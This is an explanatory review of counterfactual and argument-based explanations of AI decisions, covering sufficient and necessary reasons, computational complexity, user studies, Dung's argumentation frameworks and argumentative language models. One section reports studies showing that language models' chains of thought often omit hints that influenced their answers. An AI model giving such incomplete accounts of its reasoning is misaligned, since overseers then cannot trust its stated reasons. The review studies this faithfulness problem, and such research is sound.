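Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing explainers return credulous sufficient reasons. Their proof uses another representation theorem, for explainers that satisfy Success, Novelty and Weak Validity. Such an explainer behaves as if it ranked all possible sets of values, with every credulous sufficient reason above everything else, and returned the highest-ranked. Methods like Wachter and colleagues', which search for the nearest input with a different output, rank the credulous reasons by distance. Others prefer the fewest changed features, or sets of features that can't be made any smaller.

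The paper's example makes these methods look safer than they are. For the explainers that minimise the number of changes, it lists only {hot} and {reading} as explanations of instance 2, and only {hot} as an explanation of instance 3. By the paper's definitions, {freezing} and {skiing} also explain instance 2, and {skiing} also explains instance 3. The missing explanations are exactly the single changes that are credulous but not sceptical.

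A credulous reason guarantees a different decision only if everything else stays the same. Alice's $40,000 income is a credulous reason, so it was no longer enough once she changed jobs. An income of $45,000 is a sceptical sufficient reason, because the lender's rule is then to accept her regardless of how long she has been in her job. The stronger guarantee requires her to earn another $5,000 a year. A lender could tell her both figures.

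The five types ensure only that the decision differs from the actual one, not that it is the particular decision someone wants. If the friend asks why she is going to the cinema rather than the mountain, {hot} is a sceptical reason, but on a hot day she would go to the beach. {skiing} is only a credulous reason, yet it answers her question. The distinction doesn't matter when there are only two possible decisions, as with a loan.

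Researchers have proposed many other properties for choosing among credulous reasons, such as plausibility, which requires a counterfactual to resemble real cases. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. Some of the methods that stayed closest to the original input, including Wachter and colleagues', could produce unrealistic cases. So even methods that return the same type of counterfactual have to trade one desirable property against another.

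The benchmark also covers global methods that Amgoud and Cooper overlook when they call Amgoud and Ben-Naim's paper the only notable work on global counterfactuals. One of these, AReS, looks for a single fixed change that would alter the decision for a whole population. A fixed change works for everyone who received a decision exactly when it is a global sufficient reason against that decision. For example, "earn $45,000" works for every refused applicant if and only if nobody who earns $45,000 is refused.

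Such changes seem hard to find in practice. Furman and colleagues report that, for a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, AReS's changes worked in only 17% of cases. Two other methods, GLOBE-CE and GLANCE, almost always succeeded, but they set only the direction of the change and let its size vary from person to person.

### How hard counterfactuals are to compute

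Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP-hard problems have no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. The same is true of co-NP-complete problems, where the hard part is typically proving that no counterexample exists.

Amgoud and Cooper study classifiers written as logical formulas over $n$ yes-or-no features, and ask how hard it is to check a proposed explanation and to find one. Checking a credulous sufficient reason is easy, because it takes only one run of the classifier with the new values. Checking a global reason or a sceptical sufficient reason is co-NP-complete, since a counterexample could be among as many as $2^n$ instances. Checking that a counterfactual is the nearest one is just as hard, because it requires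 ruling out every nearer one.

They claim that one run is also enough to check an explanation whose set of features can't be made any smaller. But their proof tests only whether the decision changes, not whether a smaller set would also have changed it. Checking both is also co-NP-hard, by the construction they use for explainers that minimise the number of changes.

Finding an explanation is NP-hard for four of the five types. Even a credulous reason can be hard to find, because the formula might give a different answer for only one of the $2^n$ instances.

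The exception is the sceptical sufficient reason. With yes-or-no features, the explainer can reverse every feature at once and run the classifier. If the decision changes, the reversed instance is a sceptical sufficient reason. If it doesn't, none exists, because the reversed instance contains every possible set of new values. This method correctly finds nothing for the lamp. But when it does find a reason, the person learns only that the decision would have been different if everything about them had been different. The method also stops working when features can have three or more values, and the problem becomes NP-hard.

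Counterfactuals are often easier to find for real classifiers than for arbitrary formulas. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results for the nearest counterfactual. Finding it takes polynomial time for decision trees, monotonic classifiers (where raising a feature can never lower the outcome) and perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as Alice's lender does. It is NP-hard for ordinary neural networks and for combinations of several perceptrons or trees. Requiring the counterfactual to be plausible can make the problem hard even for a single perceptron, if a neural network tests plausibility.

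Finding a nearly optimal answer is also hard in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for Wachter and colleagues' formula can guarantee a value within even an exponentially large factor of the best possible one. This holds for neural networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees, and classifiers that copy the decisions of the nearest known cases.

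Their proofs assume yes-or-no features, and much less is known about continuous ones such as income. Explainers can also find useful counterfactuals in practice despite the worst cases. In Furman and colleagues' benchmark, computation times ranged from under a second to more than 470 seconds. Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for a reasonably good counterfactual rather than the best one. But a lender that can't find the nearest counterfactual shouldn't tell Alice that it has shown her the smallest change that would have worked.

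### Do necessary reasons suit people better?

Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, "seem more compatible with human preferences" than sufficient ones. They cite cognitive science for the claim that people prefer short explanations and argue that necessary reasons are shorter and fewer, but they ran no experiment. They also see an advantage in one necessary reason being able to cover many changes. For example, "if it had not been hot" covers both mild and freezing days.

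The numbers differ partly because of how the explanations are counted. Instance 1 has one global necessary reason and eight global sufficient ones, but six of the eight are complete descriptions of a day, which a sensible explainer would not show. Removing every explanation that contains a shorter one leaves only {mild} and {freezing}.

The evidence that people prefer brevity is also weaker than it looks. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023), apparently an earlier version of a work that Amgoud and Cooper cite, appeals instead to a preference for "coherent, broad explanations". In its experiment, 207 people learned to predict a system's judgements about who earned more than $50,000. Some saw a different counterfactual for each person, such as 62 hours of work a week for Mary and 45 for Joe. Others saw the same figure, 50 hours, for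 everyone in a group of similar people, and this modestly improved their understanding. But both versions gave new values for the hours worked, which are sufficient reasons, so the experiment isn't evidence that necessary reasons are better.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested brevity more directly. They asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Overall, the number of changed features had almost no correlation with the ratings. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity, and they found no clear pattern for heart disease. They may have the mushroom and obesity results the wrong way round, because 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no" on their questionnaire,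 and they don't mention reversing the scores. Either way, the preference was not consistent across topics. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

These results concern the number of changes in sufficient reasons, so they don't directly compare the two forms. But they suggest that a short explanation isn't necessarily a good one. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) likewise reports a pilot study in which standard quality measures did not match users' preferences.

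Amgoud and Cooper's introduction gives an argument for favouring sufficient reasons. They cite Byrne's view that people affected by a decision often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome. A necessary reason shows what must change, but not what should replace it.

Alice has no necessary reason, not even a sceptical one. "If your income had not been $20,000" fails because the lender would also have refused her at $10,000 or $30,000. The same goes for her one year in the job, and for both facts together. This will often happen with numerical features, since a number can change by too little or in the wrong direction. In the example about the friend, seven of the nine instances have a sceptical necessary reason and only the three beach days have a global one.

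Necessary reasons work better when a feature has only two values. "If the motorcyclist had not been there" is a good answer for the passenger whose car braked. But with two values the local forms are equivalent, because "not there" leaves only one alternative, and a necessary reason is no more compact than a sufficient one. A necessary reason covers more changes only when features have three or more values, and in those cases it may not exist.

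## How can a decision be represented as a set of arguments?

The methods described so far leave out what happens between a system's input and its output. Another approach represents the decision as a set of conflicting arguments for and against it, and works out which of them to accept. Most of this work builds on Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995).

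### Arguments and attacks

An argumentation framework is a pair $(A, R)$, where $A$ is a set of arguments and $R$ records which arguments attack which. It can be drawn as a graph, with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. The theory does not use the content of the arguments.

Dung gives the example of two people from warring countries who disagree about who is blocking negotiations. The first speaker says that talks are impossible because the second's government doesn't recognise the first's. The second replies that the lack of recognition is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, so neither side has won. The first speaker then calls the second's government a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. This third argument attacks the second speaker's reply, and nothing attacks the third argument, so the first speaker wins.

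A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. The set is *admissible* if it defends all its members and none of them attack each other or themselves. An equivalent method, which is easier to carry out by hand, gives every argument one of three labels:

- An argument is **in** if all its attackers are out. An argument with no attackers is therefore always in.
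- An argument is **out** if at least one of its attackers is in.
- Any other argument is **undecided**.

In the dispute about negotiations, the accusation of terrorism is in, so the second speaker's reply is out. The first speaker's original argument is in because that reply was its only attacker.

### Why the car braked

The self-driving car's decision to brake for the box can be written as five arguments:

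- B: The car should brake.
- S: The car should swerve into the left lane.
- C: A motorcyclist is on the left.
- D: The sensor reading that showed the motorcyclist is unreliable.
- E: A second sensor confirms the motorcyclist.

Each one attacks the next in this chain:

$$E \to D \to C \to S \to B$$

S attacks B because the car prefers changing lanes to braking hard. The labels follow one at a time, starting from E:

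1. Nothing attacks E, so E is in.
2. E attacks D, so D is out.
3. D is the only attacker of C, so C is in.
4. C attacks S, so S is out.
5. S is the only attacker of B, so B is in, and the car brakes.

Dung does the same calculation with a function $F$, where $F(X)$ is the set of all arguments that $X$ defends. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers, so $F(\emptyset) = \{E\}$. Applying $F$ twice more gives $\{E, C\}$ and then $\{E, C, B\}$, and further applications don't change the set.

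A list of accepted arguments is not yet a good explanation, because some of them may have had no influence on the decision, as Borg and Bex (2024) point out in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*. For example, an argument for turning on the car's headlights could be accepted without having anything to do with braking. They count an argument as relevant if it attacks or defends the one in question, directly or indirectly, and doesn't attack itself. C defends braking directly, and E defends it indirectly by defending C. The passenger probably only wants to hear about C, but an accident investigator could follow the chain back to E and ask about the second sensor.

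### When the attacks form a circle

The car's graph has only one possible labelling. Dung proves that this is true of every graph without an endless chain of attacks, which for a finite graph means that no attacks form a circle. When attacks do form a circle, there may be several reasonable sets of arguments to accept. A rule for choosing among them is called a *semantics*, and Dung defines four.

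A **complete** extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. In the part of the car's graph with only E, D and C, the set {E} is admissible but not complete, because it defends C but does not contain it. The complete extension is {E, C}. Martin Caminada later proved that the complete extensions are exactly the sets of "in" arguments that the labelling rules allow.

The **grounded** extension is the smallest complete extension, and suits a cautious reasoner. For example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist (P), and a Republican, which suggests that he was not (Q). P and Q attack each other. One can accept P, accept Q or leave both undecided, and the grounded extension leaves both undecided.

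A **preferred** extension is an admissible set that can't get any larger without ceasing to be admissible. Nixon's case has two, {P} and {Q}.

A **stable** extension is a set without internal attacks that attacks every argument outside it, so it leaves no argument undecided. {P} and {Q} are both stable, but some graphs have no stable extension. The simplest is a single argument that attacks itself, and another is three arguments that each attack the next in a circle.

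| Attacks | Complete | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E → D → C | {E, C} | {E, C} | {E, C} | {E, C} |
| P ⇄ Q | ∅, {P}, {Q} | ∅ | {P}, {Q} | {P}, {Q} |
| X → X | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | none |
| X → Y → Z → X | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | none |

Dung argues that a body of knowledge can lack a stable extension without containing a mistake, contrary to what some researchers had assumed. He gives the example of three people who each love the next one in a circle. No pairing among them is stable, but the graph describes their situation correctly.

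The choice of semantics can determine what a car does. Suppose that both sensors share a power supply, so that the reason for doubting the first reading is also a reason for doubting the second. D and E now attack each other. There are two preferred extensions: {E, C, B}, in which the car brakes, and {D, S}, in which it swerves. The grounded extension is empty. Borg and Bex distinguish sceptical acceptance, where an argument must be in every extension, from credulous acceptance, where one is enough. Here both manoeuvres are credulously accepted, but neither is sceptically accepted. The car still has to act, so its designers need a tie-breaking rule, such as braking when in doubt. That rule would be part of the reason the car braked, even though it isn't in any of the five arguments.

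### Where the arguments come from

A graph can match a decision without being faithful to it. Suppose a neural network drives the car and brakes for any large box, even when the next lane is free. If the next lane was occupied on every recorded drive with a large box, the five-argument graph could match all of the network's recorded decisions. According to the graph, the car would have swerved if the motorcyclist had not been there. This counterfactual is false of the car, because the network would still have braked. The risk of this mismatch depends on where the graph came from.

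The risk that an argument graph misrepresents how a system reached its decision is lowest when the system decides by evaluating the graph. Borg and Bex discuss an argumentation system in use at the Netherlands Police. In such a system, whatever is true of the step from arguments to decision is also true of the system. The arguments can still rest on bad information. In Winikoff's example of a car that hit a pedestrian, the fault was in the image processing, so a faithful graph would have shown correct reasoning from a false premise.

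Designers can also translate existing rules into arguments. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a lender that grants loans only to people in continuous employment, meaning they are in work and have taken no career breaks. A designer could represent this rule with an argument for granting the loan because the applicant is in work, and a second argument, that the applicant has taken a career break, which attacks the first. The graph is easy to check against the rule because the two features have only four combinations. Dung showed that several established ways of reasoning with rules and exceptions are special cases of his theory, so many larger sets of rules can also be translated exactly.

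Arguments can also come from past cases instead of rules. Suppose the lender normally approves people in work, once refused someone who had taken a career break, and once approved someone whose break was parental leave. Each case becomes an argument for its own outcome and attacks the more general case that went the other way. A new applicant who took parental leave gets the loan, because the parental-leave case defeats the career-break case. If software decides new applications this way, the graph is faithful to those decisions, but not necessarily to the old ones, because the loan officers who made them may have had other reasons. The survey *Argumentative XAI* (2021) cites work on frameworks mined from data and on argument-based explanations of schedules and plans.

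The greatest risk comes from fitting a graph to an already trained model. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020) proposed explaining neural networks this way to show more than which inputs mattered. *ILLC* (2025) describes a later method, SpArX, which compresses a network and converts the smaller version into a graph. Compression makes the graph readable but can lose part of what the network does, and *ILLC* tries to keep the result closer to the network's structure.

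In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) built graphs for language models that judge whether a statement is true. They treated the model's internal state at each layer, for certain words of the prompt, as an argument. Each argument counts for or against the statement depending on how strongly the state points towards the words "True" and "False". They then combined the arguments with a formula designed to match the model. The graph's verdicts agreed with the model's up to 97% of the time. When the two disagree, the graph explains a verdict that the model didn't give.

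A set of arguments can also match a model's answers without matching its reasons, as the car with the large box shows. Chen and colleagues recognise this and aim to approximate the model's internal structure as well as its answers. Using the model's internal states is a good start, but they describe these states as arguments only metaphorically.

### Arguments written by a language model

A language model asked for its reasons may leave out something that influenced its answer. Many models write a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. To test whether these steps are faithful, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a note that an authority favours one answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason with reinforcement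 learning mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the study only tested hints that invited the model to agree with the user. The review also concludes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserted errors into chains of thought to see whether the text that followed would change, and found that the causal role of the written reasoning depends on the task's difficulty. So a chain of thought sometimes influences the answer, but readers can't assume that it includes every influence.

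*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) offers a plausible reason why a chain of thought can be unfaithful. Training scores a chain of thought by the answer it leads to, and a model can reach the right answer without following the steps it wrote. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trace how a model's internal reasoning develops with each word and train a classifier to detect where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful.

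*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a language model writes an argument for a claim and an argument against it, then rates how convincing each one is. A fixed formula combines the ratings into a score, and the claim counts as true if the score is above 0.5. For the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, the model rated the supporting argument 0.85 and the opposing one 0.70. The formula gave the claim a score of 0.75, making the verdict "true". The same model had answered "false" both when asked directly and when it used a chain of thought.

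The method was about as accurate as a chain of thought in tests on three sets of 500 claims. With GPT-4o on medical claims, for example, its best version was right 83% of the time, compared with 85% for a chain of thought. Its advantage is that the verdict is guaranteed to follow from the arguments and their ratings.

This guarantee doesn't cover how the model produced the arguments and ratings. A hint in the question could raise a rating from 0.6 to 0.9 without appearing in any argument. The same limit applies to counterfactuals. Anyone can use the formula to check the claim "If the opposing argument had been rated 0.9, the verdict would have been different", because it only changes a rating in the graph. They can't check "If the patient had been younger, the verdict would have been different" this way, because the model might write new arguments and change all the ratings for a younger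 patient.

In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) went on to train the models that write and rate the arguments, and added a third verdict, "uncertain". On 750 claims, training the rating model raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.7%. The best version of the same language model that answered directly, without arguments, scored 65.9%. But on a second set of 1,746 real-world claims, the best direct version did slightly better than any version with arguments.

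The paper calls the result faithful "by construction", but one of its own tests shows that this doesn't guarantee that the ratings reflect argument quality. GPT-5 wrote groups of four arguments in descending order of quality, and the test measured how well each rating model reproduced that order, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The untrained model scored 0.88, while the trained model that was most accurate on the 750 claims scored 0.71. Training had made it better at reaching correct verdicts but worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. Adding rewards for correct ranking and for consistency raised the agreement to 0.92, but accuracy on the 750 claims fell back to 58.4%. A user who read the more accurate model's ratings as measures of argument quality would often be misled.

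### Contesting a decision

Even an imperfect graph gives people something specific to object to. The GDPR already gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. Leofante and colleagues argue that AI systems should be contestable, so that people can challenge a decision and have the system corrected if they are right. They say this requires an explanation, grounds for the challenge, a way to correct the system, and interaction between the two sides, and that computational argumentation is ideally suited to all of these.

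When the lender refuses an applicant who has had a career break, a counterfactual would tell them that they would have got the loan without the break. The rules show that the lender doesn't count employment with a break as continuous, which gives the applicant grounds to object that this definition is unfair to people who take parental leave. If the lender agrees, it can add an exception, which is represented in the graph as a new argument that attacks the career-break argument.

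Leofante and colleagues criticise counterfactual methods for giving a single answer, allowing no follow-up questions and revealing nothing about the steps behind the decision. They also say these methods don't account for the possibility that the decision is wrong. This last criticism seems too strong, since a counterfactual can help someone notice a mistake in their records, although it can't show that the lender has defined continuous employment badly.

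Argumentative language models let users contest a decision by changing the graph of arguments behind it. In a 2024 example from Freedman and colleagues, the system wrongly rejected a claim because it had rated a fallacious opposing argument 0.9. Lowering the rating to 0.5 corrected the verdict. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) is a public website where people can inspect such graphs and contest them.

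Freedman and colleagues also prove that, with their formula, raising the rating of an argument that favours the claim never lowers the claim's score, though the score may stay the same. The proof doesn't guarantee that the user's changes are right. A user who lowered the rating of a sound opposing argument could turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

Those corrections apply only to one case. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system designed so that corrections carry over to later cases. It uses a language model to turn clinical guidelines on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, into a general graph of arguments for each of nine treatments. Each argument has a condition, such as a limit on how ill the patient is. For a new patient, the language model only extracts the relevant facts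 from the case description, and the system then removes the arguments whose conditions don't apply. Because the model doesn't write new arguments for each case, counterfactuals about the patient are also more dependable.

The researchers tested the system on 360 invented patients, using labels from rules that an oncologist had helped to write. In one case, the system ranked high-dose radiotherapy and surgery above a more suitable drug. The researchers adjusted the ratings of the arguments about radiotherapy and clarified the descriptions of two facts that mattered for surgery. Correcting this one case raised the share of recommendations that matched the labels from 80% to 88% across all the patients.

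This result is promising, but the conditions for contestation were favourable. The researchers made the corrections themselves and deliberately started from a version of the system with moderate performance. The patients were combinations of the same five characteristics, so a correction for one was likely to help many others. The same language model had matched the labels 88% of the time without any graph. Nobody has yet shown that patients or doctors would make equally good corrections, and Leofante and colleagues accept that their general claim still needs evidence.

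### Has the opacity only moved?

Someone has to choose the arguments and attacks before a system can evaluate them, and the evaluation can't reveal a bad choice. In the car's original graph, E is in because nothing attacks it, but that could be because nobody thought of the shared power supply. Similarly, the first speaker in Dung's dispute wins with an accusation that may be false.

Using a language model to build the graph makes these choices harder to inspect. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), which reconstructs arguments from text, notes that it is often unclear what should count as an argument. *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection* (2026) warns that where an argument begins and ends is a matter of interpretation, and that a model may present a subjective analysis as an objective one. An argument's initial score also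 depends on judgment. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) points out that the framework sets only the score's range, so an assessor has to supply the number.

The share of ArgEval's recommendations that matched the labels ranged from 44% to 88%, depending on the language model and a few design settings. Dejl and colleagues suggest that the results vary this much because a flaw in the general graph affects every later patient.

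Still, it helps to know which part of the process is opaque. When ArgEval recommended unsuitable surgery, the researchers could see that the graph contained the right reasons against operating. The language model had failed to identify them as relevant to a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, so the researchers knew which step to fix. An investigator who doubts argument E can similarly test the second sensor. A language model's rating of 0.9 for an argument is much harder to check, because there is no agreed correct value to compare it with.

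## How is a counterfactual computed from an argumentation framework?

An investigator who doubts the second sensor may want to know what the car would have done without that sensor's report. In the car's chain of attacks, $E \to D \to C \to S \to B$, the second sensor's confirmation (E) defeats the doubt about the first reading (D). The motorcyclist's presence (C) therefore rules out swerving (S), so the car brakes (B). An explainer can get a counterfactual from a graph like this in two main ways. It can change the graph and work out the labels again, or it can keep the graph and look for another labelling that the graph allows.

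### Changing the graph

In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Argumentation Frameworks*, Sakama (2014) starts from an accepted argument and asks what would follow if it were rejected. According to Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, Sakama uses two edits:

- To reject an accepted argument, add a new argument that attacks it and that nothing attacks.
- To accept a rejected argument, delete every attack on it.

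To find out what would happen without E, the explainer adds a new argument K that attacks E. K is in because nothing attacks it, so E is out. As a result, D is in, C is out, S is in and B is out. The counterfactual is "If the second sensor had not confirmed the motorcyclist, the car would have swerved."

This should worry the investigator, because the edit changes only what the car accepts about the left lane, and the motorcyclist would still have been there. Rejecting C also puts S in and B out, which gives the passenger's counterfactual, "If there had been no motorcyclist on the left, the car would have swerved."

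Oddly, the edit to C leaves E labelled "in", so in the imagined case the second sensor confirms a motorcyclist who isn't there. Liu and colleagues, following Judea Pearl's model of interventions in causal networks, require that once an edit fixes an argument's label, the label no longer depends on the argument's attackers. This is reasonable for finding out what the decision depended on, but less convincing as a description of another drive, since the second sensor would normally not confirm a motorcyclist in an empty lane.

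Accepting D or S would also have made the car swerve, so four edits would change the decision. In a single chain, changing any argument changes every label after it. The explainer therefore needs another rule for choosing which edits to tell people about, such as naming only the argument that directly defends braking.

It also needs a description of the edit in words, because K has no content. E could be out because the second sensor reported an empty lane, or because the sensor was broken and its report was worthless. The labels are the same in both cases, but an engineer would respond differently to each case.

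An edited graph can have more than one labelling. Suppose again that the sensors share a power supply, so that D and E attack each other, but that a mechanic tested the supply this morning. The test adds an argument, F, which attacks D. F is in, D is out, and the car brakes. If the explainer rejects F, it no longer settles the conflict between D and E, and there are two preferred labellings, one in which the car brakes and one in which it swerves. The right counterfactual is "If the mechanic had not tested the power supply, the car *might* have swerved."

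Sakama defines two counterfactual conditionals based on David Lewis's logic, which distinguishes "would" from "might". Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish results that hold in every labelling of the changed graph from results that hold in at least one.

They also use a third edit, from Rienstra, which makes an argument undecided by deleting the attacks on it and having it attack itself. In the original chain, making C undecided leaves S and B undecided too. If it had been unclear whether a motorcyclist was there, the car would have had to use its tie-breaking rule.

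### Keeping the graph

Alfano, Greco and colleagues leave the graph alone in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2024). They start from the labelling that the system actually chose and look for the closest alternative in which a particular argument, the goal, has a different label. The distance between two labellings is the number of arguments they label differently:

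$$\delta(L, L') = |\{a : L(a) \neq L'(a)\}|$$

A labelling $L'$ is a counterfactual of $L$ for the goal $g$ if $L'(g) \neq L(g)$ and no other labelling that changes $g$ is closer to $L$. The chosen semantics must allow both labellings.

For example, suppose *a* and *b* attack each other, and *b* attacks *c*. Arguments *a* and *b* could be the Quaker and Republican arguments about Nixon's pacifism, and *c* that he would vote against a war. There are two preferred labellings:

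| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by his religion | in | out | in |
| Go by his party | out | in | out |

If the system went by Nixon's religion, the other preferred labelling is the only one that changes *c*. All three labels differ, so the counterfactual is at distance 3. In words, if the system had gone by his party instead, it would have rejected the claim that Nixon would vote against a war. The facts about Nixon stay the same in this counterfactual, and only the way the system resolves the conflict between his religion and his party changes.

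Complete semantics also allows a labelling that leaves all three arguments undecided. This labelling is also at distance 3, so there are two counterfactuals. Alfano and colleagues suggest a weighted distance that could break such ties, in which a change between in and out counts as 2 and a change to or from undecided counts as 1. The undecided labelling is then at distance 3 and the other at distance 6.

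The main example is a chef who offers fish, meat or pasta with white or red wine, but doesn't serve white wine with meat or pasta. Each dish attacks the other dishes, the two wines attack each other, and meat and pasta attack white wine. The stable labellings are the four possible menus: fish with white, fish with red, meat with red, and pasta with red.

The chef suggests meat with red wine, and the customer says she likes everything except the meat because she is a vegetarian. Fish with red and pasta with red each change two labels, while fish with white changes four, so the two menus with red wine are the counterfactuals. Fish doesn't suit a vegetarian, but the method still includes it because it takes into account only that she wants to avoid meat, not her reason.

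The distance also depends on how finely the chef's graph describes each dish. Suppose the chef adds an argument for serving grated cheese, which fish and meat both attack, so that cheese is in if and only if pasta is. Switching from meat to pasta now changes three labels, while switching to fish still changes two, so fish is the only counterfactual left. Alice's explanation for her refused loan changed in the same accidental way when her income was recorded in thousands.

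Weights can correct this, for example by making a change to fish count as a larger difference, but someone has to choose them. Weighted counterfactuals can also be unhelpful. On a smaller menu without pasta, under complete semantics, the nearest weighted alternative to meat with red wine keeps the red wine and leaves the choice between fish and meat undecided. Alfano and colleagues instead list a labelling in which the wines are undecided, but it is farther away by their own definition. They also offer a stricter definition in which an accepted goal must become rejected, not just undecided, so the customer would get a definite main dish.

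### When there is only one labelling

The car's original graph has only one complete labelling, so the search for the closest alternative labelling returns nothing, whichever argument is the goal. The same is true of any graph under grounded semantics, which always gives exactly one labelling.

Liu and colleagues count this empty result as a failure, because they consider it a basic principle that an explanation method should return something, and the decision to brake clearly had causes. Alfano and colleagues have a partial answer, because they set out to find what should be different in a solution rather than in the graph. On that reading, an empty result means that the system could not have decided otherwise given these arguments and attacks. But the passenger wants to know what would have made the car swerve, and for her question Liu and colleagues are right to call an empty result a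 failure.

When D and E attack each other and there is no mechanic, the braking and swerving labellings disagree about all five arguments, so the closest counterfactual to braking is at distance 5. Rejecting E with Sakama's edit gives the same five labels as that counterfactual. However, the edit represents a car that has lost its second sensor's report, while the closest labelling represents a car with the same information and a different tie-breaking rule.

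### "Even if" explanations

A *semifactual* describes a change that would not have changed the decision. For example, the lender could tell Alice, "Even if your income had been $30,000, we would have refused you." Alfano and colleagues define a semifactual as a labelling that is as far as possible from the actual one but gives the goal the same label. In their example, a customer who has had meat with red wine wants to keep the wine and otherwise try new flavours. The semifactuals are fish with red wine and pasta with red wine.

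A semifactual can be informative when there is no counterfactual. Suppose that nobody disputes the motorcyclist, and there are two more arguments about the left lane. One is that the lane is icy because the temperature is below zero (I), and the other is that it isn't icy because a lorry has gritted the road (G). I and G attack each other, and C and I both attack swerving:

$$C \to S \to B, \qquad I \to S, \qquad I \leftrightarrows G$$

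The car brakes in both preferred labellings because C is always in and is enough to defeat S. If the car accepted that the lane was icy, the farthest labelling in which it still brakes is the one where it accepts that the lane was gritted. The passenger can then learn that the car would have braked even if the lane had not been icy.

Unlike a counterfactual, a semifactual always exists, because the actual labelling counts as one if no labelling farther away qualifies. Some semifactuals are therefore uninformative. For the car's original graph, the only semifactual is that the car would have braked if everything had been the same.

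### How hard the search is

The closest labelling is easy to find among four menus, but a large graph can have an enormous number of labellings. Alfano and colleagues compare how hard it is to answer questions about counterfactuals and ordinary questions about acceptance. Their results use some complexity classes beyond NP and co-NP. For a Σ₂ problem, even checking a guess can require solving a co-NP problem. For a Π₂ problem, the task is to show that no such guess works. Problems in Θ₂ can be solved in polynomial time with a small number of calls to a solver for NP problems, and those in Θ₃ use a solver for Σ₂ problems instead.

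| Question | Complete | Stable | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any labelling? | always | NP-complete | always |
| Is this a valid labelling? | polynomial | polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| Is the argument in under some labelling? | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is it in under every labelling? | polynomial | co-NP-complete | Π₂-complete |
| Does some labelling within distance *k* change the goal? | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
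| Is this labelling a counterfactual? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | Π₂-complete |
| Is another argument in under some counterfactual? | NP-hard, in Θ₂ | NP-hard, in Θ₂ | Σ₂-hard, in Θ₃ |
| Is it in under every counterfactual? | co-NP-hard, in Θ₂ | co-NP-hard, in Θ₂ | Π₂-hard, in Θ₃ |

The first four rows are the ordinary questions. Semifactuals have the same entries as counterfactuals, with "at least *k*" in place of "within *k*" and a goal that keeps its label. Weighted distances and the stricter condition on the goal don't change any of the results.

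The added difficulty is clearest when checking an answer. Under complete or stable semantics, a computer can quickly check that a labelling is valid by applying the rules to each argument. To check that the labelling is a counterfactual, it must also rule out every closer labelling that changes the goal, as with nearest counterfactuals for classifiers.

Finding a counterfactual can be hard even when distance doesn't matter. If we add to any graph an argument *g* that attacks every original argument and is attacked by each of them, then accepting *g* alone gives a stable labelling. Any stable labelling that rejects *g* contains a stable labelling of the original graph, so finding a counterfactual for *g* is as hard as finding out whether the original graph has a stable labelling.

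A simple procedure gives the upper limits in the last two rows. To find out whether pasta is on any of the closest menus without meat, a program first finds the smallest distance at which such a menu exists. It can do this with few calls to the solver by repeatedly halving the range of possible distances. One more call then checks whether a meatless menu at that distance includes pasta.

Trying Sakama's edits one at a time takes less computation under grounded semantics. There is only one edit to try for each argument, and a computer can find the grounded labelling in polynomial time.

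### Handing the search to a solver

Alfano and colleagues don't write a search program of their own. They translate the problem into answer set programming, a style of programming in which the user writes rules for what counts as a solution and a general-purpose solver finds the solutions. For the vegetarian customer, the translation has five parts:

1. List the five arguments and all the attacks between them.
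2. Add the rules for stable labellings. Every argument is either in or out, no argument that is in attacks another that is in, and every argument that is out has an attacker that is in.
3. Forbid any labelling in which meat is in.
4. Give a penalty for each other argument whose label differs from the original menu.
5. Ask for the labellings with the fewest penalties.

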